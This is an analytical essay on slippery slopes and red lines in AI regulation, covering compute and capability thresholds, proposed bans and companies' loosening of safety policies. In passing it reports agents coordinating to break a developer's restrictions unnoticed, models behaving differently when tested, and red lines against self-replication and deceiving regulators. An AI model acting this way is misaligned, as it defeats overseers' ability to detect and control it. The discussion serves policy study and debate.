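A slope can be slippery even if nobody's values change the way Gandhi's do when he takes the pills. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The first decision might lower the cost of the second, change people's attitudes or shift political power.

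His example of falling costs is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would fail with only 42% of the vote. A proposal for cameras alone would pass with 56%, made up of 14% from the middle group and 42% from the largest. A few years later, with the cameras already up, someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. Nobody now objects to the cost, so the proposal passes with 60%, and the voters who wanted cameras alone have helped bring about the result they most dislike.

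Volokh explains in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that attitudes can change because people take the existence of a law as evidence that the reasons for it are sound. The stated reason for moving a limit is therefore nearly as important as the new limit. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe arguments as layered, with theories influencing which rules people choose and rules influencing their decisions. If Parliament extended the limit on embryo research simply because the research is useful, it would endorse a theory that also supports the next extension.

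Another of Alexander's examples shows a shift in power. In an imaginary country, 49% of the people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1% each. Members of one religion don't mind when the government bans three others that they dislike. But if the banned believers drop out of politics, the remaining religions have 48% of the population, and the atheists can outvote them. In *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, Volokh adds that a first step can also change the voting rules, including any requirement for a supermajority (a share of the vote larger than a bare majority).

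### When a slope argument is sound

People often answer a slippery slope argument by saying that we could take the first step and refuse the second. Volokh replies that "we" are voters who disagree with one another. A voter who wants only cameras can draw a clear line between cameras and face recognition, but other voters will decide whether to keep to it.

Slope arguments can also be so general that they apply to every law, and then they give no reason to reject one law in particular. Any tax could be a step towards confiscation, and any search warrant a step towards a police state, but governments need both. Someone who warns of a slope should be able to say who would take the next step and why the first step would make them more likely to take it.

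How much a change raises the chance of the next step matters as well. Suppose the change would do 10 units of good, and the step people fear would do 100 units of harm. If the change raises the chance of that step from 5% to 10%, it adds 5 units of expected harm and is still worth making. If it raises the chance to 25%, it adds 20 units and isn't. Opponents often count the whole 100, as if the next step were certain after the change and impossible without it.

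Not every middle position gives way. Volokh considers a public in which 30% want no cameras, 40% want cameras alone and 30% want cameras with face recognition. Both outer groups prefer cameras alone to the opposite extreme. The middle group can then join the supporters of face recognition to install cameras, and join the opponents of cameras to block face recognition. The slippery slope appears when enough people like the middle option least. Some voters, for example, think cameras are a waste of money but would want face recognition once the money is spent, to get the most out of them.

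Refusing to change a limit can also start a slippery slope. If most of the people who have to obey the limit come to see it as absurd, they may stop supporting any limit. That risk is harder to estimate, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as zero just because it comes from inaction.

### Advancing without crossing the line

An opponent who can't get a line moved may find a way round it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) treats a crisis between states as a contest in which one state sets red lines and the other looks for gains it can take without crossing them.

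The usual way to move a line is the *fait accompli*. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares it to a thief who grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man won't fight to get it back. The thief makes no threat, so he doesn't need to be believed. He must take only a little, because a victim who stands to lose everything will fight. A state that does this repeatedly is using salami tactics, which *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines as "the repeated use of limited faits accomplis" to gain influence.

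Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line easy to exploit:

- An arbitrary line has nothing to set it apart from the places on either side, so a small advance past it doesn't look like a challenge.
- An imprecise line leaves doubt about where it runs.
- An incomplete line leaves a way round.
- An unverifiable line lets someone cross it without anybody being able to prove it.

In the Berlin blockade, one of his two main cases, both sides exploited an incomplete line. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. An attack on the Western garrisons would have meant war, but Soviet troops could block a road without firing a shot. The Western powers had no written guarantee of access by land, and they might have had to shoot first to force a convoy through. They flew in food and coal instead. The Soviet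 Union then faced the same difficulty, because its forces could stop the aircraft only by shooting them down. It lifted the blockade in May 1949.

Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either a stretch of unclear border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. Such areas surely make up much less than two-thirds of the world's frontiers, so the figure suggests that states look for them. To know how much a grey area raises the risk of a land grab, one would also have to count the grey areas that nobody seized.

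Even a precise line can fail. In his 2018 talk, Altman calls a clear declaration "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as a small force stationed where an attacker could not avoid fighting it. The Western troops in Berlin could not have defeated a Soviet army, but their presence would have made it hard for their governments to stay out of a war. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* likewise argues that red lines work best when a government has already committed itself to act.

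A regulator's version of a tripwire is a penalty that takes effect unless somebody stops it. If a laboratory's licence lapses automatically when it misses an inspection, officials don't have to find the courage to revoke it. But Altman warns that deploying a tripwire can itself provoke the other side, and an automatic penalty will sometimes hit a laboratory that missed an inspection because of a flood.

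### Choices for the drafter

Because of these mechanisms, a drafter writing the procedure for changing a limit first has to decide who may change it. Gandhi's friend is a good model, because the power to move the line belongs to someone the pressure doesn't reach. An agency that depends on an industry's goodwill is a poor choice to control a limit on that industry, though it may be the only body that understands the measurements. The drafter can let the agency update the method of measurement and leave the limit to the legislature. But a new method can change who is over the limit while the stated limit stays the same, as a larger allowance for error in breath tests would, so the agency should have to publish this effect for each technical change.

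A supermajority requirement can make the first step safer. Suppose the law that installs the cameras also requires a two-thirds vote to add face recognition. A later proposal to add it would fail with 60% support, so voters who want only cameras can support them without fearing that face recognition will follow. Volokh makes this point about constitutional rights, which let people accept a modest restriction because a court would stop a severe one. Without such a guarantee, people may reject a useful measure only because they fear the next one.

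The guarantee gives little protection if a bare majority can repeal it. Under a British law of 2011, an early election needed the votes of two-thirds of MPs, with few exceptions. In 2019 ministers failed to get two-thirds, so they had Parliament pass a short Act calling the election, which needed only an ordinary majority. A country with a written constitution can entrench a limit more firmly, but a mistaken limit will then be harder to correct.

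The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever wants to loosen a limit. Volokh suggests that voters in some areas adopt a rebuttable presumption against even small changes, opposing them unless the benefits look great. This presumption is easy to justify when the harm would be irreversible, but harder when people disagree about right and wrong, because it favours whichever side won first. The drafter can reduce that advantage by specifying what evidence would justify loosening the limit and what would justify tightening it. Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should collect that evidence.

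Review dates could help a line hold or make it easier to move. With a date in the law, an official can tell a lobbyist in the second year to come back in the tenth, but campaigners also know when to spend their money. Much depends on what happens if nobody agrees. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994, needed a new majority in Congress to last beyond ten years. Its opponents only had to prevent that majority, and the ban expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, also had an initial term, of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

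A review that leaves the limit in force unless the legislature changes it therefore seems safer than an expiry date. The law can require an independent report at fixed intervals without requiring a vote. If the limit tracks a fast-changing technology, the reports have to be frequent enough to be useful, even though this gives campaigners more chances to press for change.

### Telling revision from erosion

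Manheim, who doubts the value of AI red lines that nobody can enforce, retells a joke in which the managers of a nearly dry reservoir move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down five feet. Moving the sign could be justified if someone discovered that the lower water was clean. An outsider needs a way to tell such a discovery from an excuse, preferably without having to guess at anyone's motives.

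Three signs, all visible in public records, can help identify a justified revision. First, the people who set or keep the line have stated in advance what would be a good reason to move it. Second, there is new evidence about the harm or benefit at stake, and not just a new ability or a strong desire to cross the line. Third, the people who would gain from the change don't decide on it alone. The third sign makes the second more reliable, because a rich enough industry can usually commission new evidence.

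| Proposed change | Reasons stated in advance? | New evidence? | Do those who gain decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 mg in England and Wales | No | Partly: better crash studies, but mixed results where limits fell | No: ministers decide, after a public consultation |
| Dropping ALARA in the United States | No | Little | No, but a White House that wants more reactors ordered the review |
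| Embryo limit in Britain from 14 days to 30, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends, or to 28, as the HFEA does | No | Partly: longer culture looks feasible, but the benefits are still forecasts | No: scientists asked, and Parliament would decide |

None of the three proposals shows the first sign, perhaps because lawmakers seldom write down in advance what would change their minds, so its absence is weak evidence of erosion. Dropping ALARA looks most like erosion on the other two signs, while a later embryo limit is harder to judge.

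A change can show all three signs and still be a mistake, and a bad limit can last for decades because nobody has met the conditions for moving it. The signs are also less useful for the drink-driving proposal, which would tighten a limit. It would inconvenience drivers but benefit everyone on the road, so there is no small group of winners to watch. For ALARA, the NRC could still supply the missing sign before its final rule by stating what rise in workers' average doses would make it restore the old duty.

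## Choosing what an AI red line should measure

A careful procedure for changing a limit helps little if the limit measures the wrong thing. British lawmakers chose blood alcohol as the measure for drink-driving in 1967 and have mostly argued about the number since, but lawmakers dealing with AI haven't agreed on what to measure. The candidates are the computation used to train a model, its capabilities, what it does or is used for, and the probability that it will cause a specified harm.

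These measures run roughly from cause to effect, like the sequence from drinks to blood alcohol, bad driving and crashes. Computation is easy to count but only distantly connected to any harm. People care about the probability of harm, but nobody can yet estimate it well.

### Training compute

For an ordinary language model, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about

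6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector can use the hardware to check how many operations a developer reports for a training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A developer that understated the total tenfold would have trouble explaining how much electricity it used. Developers also know roughly what the total will be before training starts, so they can tell whether they will cross a threshold.

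Developers of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations must generally test them, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The 400-billion-parameter model would be above the European threshold but below the American ones. All three laws use their thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, and none bans a model for exceeding them.

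As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models below a fixed computation threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since European negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, a developer can now match a 10²⁵ model of that time with about a twentieth of the computation. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so the fraction could be as large as a sixth or smaller than a hundredth.

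Meanwhile, developers are spending more, so more models cross the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. It should rise if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, but fall if it is meant to catch any model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023, because developers can now produce those abilities with less computation. The EU can hardly decide whether to raise or lower the threshold until it decides which purpose the threshold serves.

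France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supports revising it. The burden on companies may be a good reason to simplify their paperwork, but it isn't evidence that models between the old and new thresholds are safe.

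The Commission can change the figure itself, through what EU law calls a delegated act. An earlier version of California's bill gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power and asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations instead. That keeps the decision with elected legislators, but they may be slow to act on the advice.

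Computation spent after training causes a different problem. A developer can let a finished model work on a question for hours instead of seconds, or give it a web browser and other tools, without adding to the training total. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, while remaining well below the European threshold. The EU partly covers this gap by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's law has no such provision. It excludes models that don't meet the compute threshold, according to the committee analysis.

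Experts disagree about how much weight to give compute. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, 268 of them from a network that advises the OECD, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Private-sector respondents gave an average rating of −0.17 to using compute to identify models for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

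Companies have an obvious stake in that question, but they're right that compute is a crude proxy. In a public consultation the researchers also ran, 26 of 45 participants wanted compute used only alongside other measures, while three thought it was enough by itself. The majority's view seems right. Counting operations is a bit like counting the drinks on a driver's bar bill, which would justify a breath test but not a conviction.

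### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a cutoff on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. Better algorithms don't make the threshold obsolete, because a small model that can help build a weapon crosses it just as a large one does.

The best-known capability thresholds are in AI companies' own published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and applying any of these thresholds requires someone to interpret its wording.

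| Framework | Threshold | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons | "significantly", "basic" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "meaningful", "counterfactual" |
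| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The model gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | "reference scenarios", "expected", "severe" |

"Counterfactual" assistance and "uplift" both mean help beyond what people would have had anyway. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful because without it, each new model would be compared only with the previous one, and small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any model crossing the threshold.

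The other words are more open to interpretation. Suppose 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 5 succeed, compared with 9 of the 100 who also have the model. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if a larger trial confirmed it, someone would have to decide whether nearly doubling a small chance of success counts as "significant" help. At present, the person who decides usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

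Trials with volunteers are the most convincing tests but take weeks or months, so developers also rely on exam questions, simulated tasks and the opinions of specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model. All these tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model that passes has the ability, but one that fails might have passed with a better prompt, another tool or more time. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may perform differently as a result.

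English laboratories lower their blood-alcohol results in case the analysis has overestimated the level. A capability test is more likely to underestimate what an AI system can do, so a regulator should start requiring safeguards somewhat below the level of capability that worries her. Toxicologists leave a similar margin when they set limits for chemicals in food, usually by dividing the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by 100, but there is no equally settled margin for AI.

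Crossing one of the companies' thresholds generally calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't necessarily stop a model's development or release, and the companies have changed some of their commitments. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by both a model's abilities and the adequacy of its safeguards, and kept "red line" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Under that definition, the thresholds in the table are closer to steps in a graded system than to red lines. That isn't a defect if the safeguards work, but a politician who cites these thresholds as proof that companies have red lines is mistaken.

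### Behaviours and uses

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. The signatories of their statement included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
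- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly"
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The original wording mixes two kinds of prohibition. A model breaks the line about power only by taking a forbidden action, but it crosses the lines about copying and cyberattacks if it is "able to" do these things, even if it never does them. Very few people would object to stopping a model that had copied itself to a stranger's computer, but the ability to copy files and rent a server is also useful in an ordinary programming assistant.

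The red line on unauthorised copying comes closest of the five to a bright line, if it is read as a ban on the act. Investigators can check whether a copy is running on a machine where nobody approved it. They have no similar test for whether an AI has "unduly" increased its power. An AI agent that asks for more storage to finish a job has increased its power slightly, and people will disagree about when such requests become undue.

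The line on deception protects the tests that the other lines depend on. Britain's 1967 drink-driving law similarly protected its alcohol tests by making it an offence to refuse a specimen.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its first signatories, more than 200 prominent people including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but didn't commit themselves to a particular list. The organisers gave examples of uses, such as mass surveillance or putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, and of behaviours, such as a system replicating itself.

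Leaving out the list probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means the signatories agreed on less than the supporters of the 14-day rule did. The rule's supporters backed the same limit for different reasons, whereas someone worried about autonomous weapons and someone worried about runaway self-improvement can both sign the Call while wanting different treaties.

Bans on particular uses of AI apply to people and organisations, which courts know how to deal with, and they don't require anyone to measure what a model can do. The EU already bans certain uses, including some forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment). In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement will not become outdated when algorithms improve, though each government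 has to trust the other to keep it.

But a prohibition on uses is little help when an agent does something its operator never asked for. A prohibition on behaviour covers that case, but usually after the event and only if someone notices. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. By its account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If the developer can miss a breach for that long, a government inspector is unlikely to find it sooner without access to the developer's logs.

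### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it limits risk directly. A risk threshold would also let a regulator compare AI with other dangers, as the ICRP compared radiation work with other jobs.

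An invented example shows why such a threshold is hard to apply. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. For small probabilities,

added risk = attempts per year × share who get past the safeguards × rise in each attempt's chance of success.

If 20 people a year would try, and a tenth of them could get past the safeguards, the model can be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. That limit rises to 1 in 200 if there are two attempts a year and the safeguards stop 99% of them, and falls to 1 in a million if there are 200 attempts and the safeguards stop half. All three sets of assumptions are guesses, and the loosest limit is 5,000 times the strictest.

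Testing would be difficult even if she knew which guess was right. To be 95% sure that a model raises the chance of success by less than 1 in 200, she would need about 600 volunteers to try a safe version of the task with the model's help and all fail. For 1 in 20,000, she would need about 60,000 volunteers. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory may also behave quite differently from terrorists in a garage.

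Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In the example, the regulator would choose the risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, publish her guesses about attackers and safeguards, and work out which test results should worry her. The calculation would still be very uncertain, but critics could challenge specific guesses. If someone showed that far more people were attempting such attacks than she had assumed, she would have a reason to tighten the capability threshold she had announced.

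### What other industries do

Regulators of older technologies use numerical risk thresholds. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank. They report that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. The French figure for core damage is 1 in 100,000. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is close to the ALARA duty described earlier.

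American food regulators set maximum pesticide residues and acceptable daily intakes for chemicals, while Denmark puts more emphasis on precaution with high-risk products. Drug regulators judge from trials whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks rather than applying a single number, so they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a cough syrup. Designers of large aircraft have to show that any failure likely to cause a crash with many deaths is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

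Engineers can't observe a one-in-a-billion risk directly, so they calculate it from the failure rates of valves, pumps and wires, which they can test by the thousand. AI developers can't do the same, because a model has no parts with known failure rates to combine, and because people trying to misuse it change their methods when one stops working.

The nuclear record is also a reason not to trust such calculations too far. Power reactors worldwide have operated for around 20,000 reactor-years, with five major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American threshold. The comparison is rough, because some of those reactors were old designs under other countries' rules, but it does not suggest that calculated risks are usually too high. If engineers can be this wrong about reactors,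 an estimate for an AI model needs a very wide margin.

Behrens and Özcan find that the four industries are more alike in how they divide responsibilities than in the numbers they use. Government agencies generally decide what risk is acceptable, companies have to prove that their products meet the standard, and outside inspectors check repeatedly. They found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves, which is less true now that the EU and several American states have passed laws. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework without setting an acceptable level of risk, and the EU's code of practice for advanced models also leaves developers to define their own risk tiers, a choice that nuclear plant operators don't have.

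The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey most firmly rejected the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (average −1.43). They also rejected leaving this to governments alone, but much less firmly (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as many strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

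The survey didn't include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea at all, which may have made respondents more likely to favour them. The answers also date from 2024, before most of the models and laws discussed here existed. Still, the preference for verification is reasonable, and it favours compute over risk estimates because outsiders can check compute but mostly can't check the estimates. The experts also broadly favoured different thresholds for different purposes, so a regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, capabilities to decide what safeguards they need, and a short list of forbidden acts and uses for the red lines themselves.

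### Writing "precursor" traits into law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most ambitious attempt to write an AI red line into American law, defines that line by capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Congress has not passed it.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's text, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors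 call the corporate death penalty.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the version unveiled later as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. The difference between matching and exceeding is large. Depending on which people and tasks are used for comparison, a model that writes code, answers medical questions and translates Portuguese as well as a competent professional could already meet the first definition, which requires only matching.

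The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because its sponsors didn't want to wait until a superintelligence existed before banning it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six.

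One good reason to act on precursors is that, if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a disaster could follow a worrying sign before a legislature had time to meet. Several of the traits are also much more closely related to what people fear than training compute is.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers by getting round restrictions, another of the listed traits, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

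The word "greatly" also leaves room for argument. The article cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with most of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree about whether that is a great acceleration, and the bill sets no numerical threshold. This vagueness matters more when the penalty could be prison than it would if the consequence were an extra round of tests. According to the article, the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

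The trait about deception is even broader. It covers a chatbot that bluffs a human at poker or plays the murderer in a detective game. A longer list also covers more harmless systems, because a system needs only one of the traits to be covered. If each of six traits wrongly covered 10% of harmless systems, independently of the others, together they would cover about 47%. In reality the traits overlap, so the total would be lower, but still higher than for any single trait.

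Neither sponsor seems to have directly answered the objection about existing systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But Reason's objection is narrower, and the bill could ban the leading models while leaving many simpler ones alone. The sponsors' summary offers a partial answer. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. It is doubtful that developers can reliably remove an ability such as deception without damaging the rest of the model.

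A supporter could also accept the objection and say that the bill is meant to catch today's models. Casar said in September that some models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should ban such systems. Sanders's office adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. This reply is consistent, but it changes the argument. Supporters would then have to defend the bill as a ban on existing products, with all the drawbacks that involves, rather than as a precaution against a machine that nobody has built.

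Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill would remove the problem with poker, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term once without defining it.

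Most of the precursor traits would fit better under the bill's rules for other advanced AI, which would require companies to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release. A precursor trait could trigger that review instead of a ban. Officials would then use test results to decide whether an acceleration was great enough to worry about, before anyone risked prison. They would be under pressure to approve, for the reasons given earlier, so Congress would probably still want to ban a few things outright. It could ban acts that leave a record, such as running a model that has copied itself without authorisation, and leave the phrase "could lead to" out of the criminal law.

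## What has happened to AI red lines as models approached them

Since 2023, AI companies have published their own limits without waiting for Congress, and their models have come close to several of them. These limits have failed in three ways. Companies rewrote a commitment as it began to restrict them, models passed the tests that should have separated safe models from dangerous ones, and researchers reported that models had crossed a line when nobody was responsible for responding.

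### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised stronger safeguards for more capable models, in steps called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

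The promise had an exception from the start, in 2023, that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 a footnote widened the exception to cover any other developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

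Anthropic's own record of changes shows how the policy loosened.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and survive on its own now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | That ability, at the level first considered, doesn't call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Dropped a sixfold margin, measured in computation, between its tests' warning level and the level it feared | Testing isn't mature enough to fix an exact margin |
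| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | Capabilities don't come in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main danger comes from large numbers of users, not from a few employees |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | One company's pause may not make the world safer |

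Each reason is plausible, and Anthropic tightened the policy in other places. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. But the timing of some changes is awkward. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the standard first took effect. Anthropic disclosed the delay in testing itself, and it may be right that rushed tests are worse tests. But missing its own deadline is weak evidence that the deadline was too strict.

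On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. For each threshold, the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second covers the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The second list now includes security good enough to stop most hostile governments from stealing a model.

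Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless.

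Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also find it impossible to build the safeguards at the highest levels. Anthropic's example was a standard from the research organisation RAND for security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

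All three rested on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while careless companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it described had not yet arisen. The argument about impossible safeguards is weaker, because a promise to pause matters only when a company cannot build the safeguards in time.

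### Rivals as an excuse

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

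Google DeepMind made a comparable change in February 2025. It wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It attached fewer conditions to this exception than OpenAI did, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it was using the exception properly.

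A clause of this kind is reasonable for one company. If a rival has already released a model that helps terrorists, releasing an equally capable one adds less danger than the first release did. But if several companies have such clauses, the least careful of them can loosen everyone's requirements. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival slows the cycle but doesn't stop it, since OpenAI could still loosen its requirements each time a rival did, as long as they stayed stricter than the rival's.

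Companies have also abandoned limits that were easy to check. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications of their models, and all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Some people will welcome that, because they want democracies to have the best AI. But a company can easily tell whether its customer is an army, so ambiguous tests can't be the whole explanation for what happened to the companies' other limits.

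### Tests that nearly every model passes

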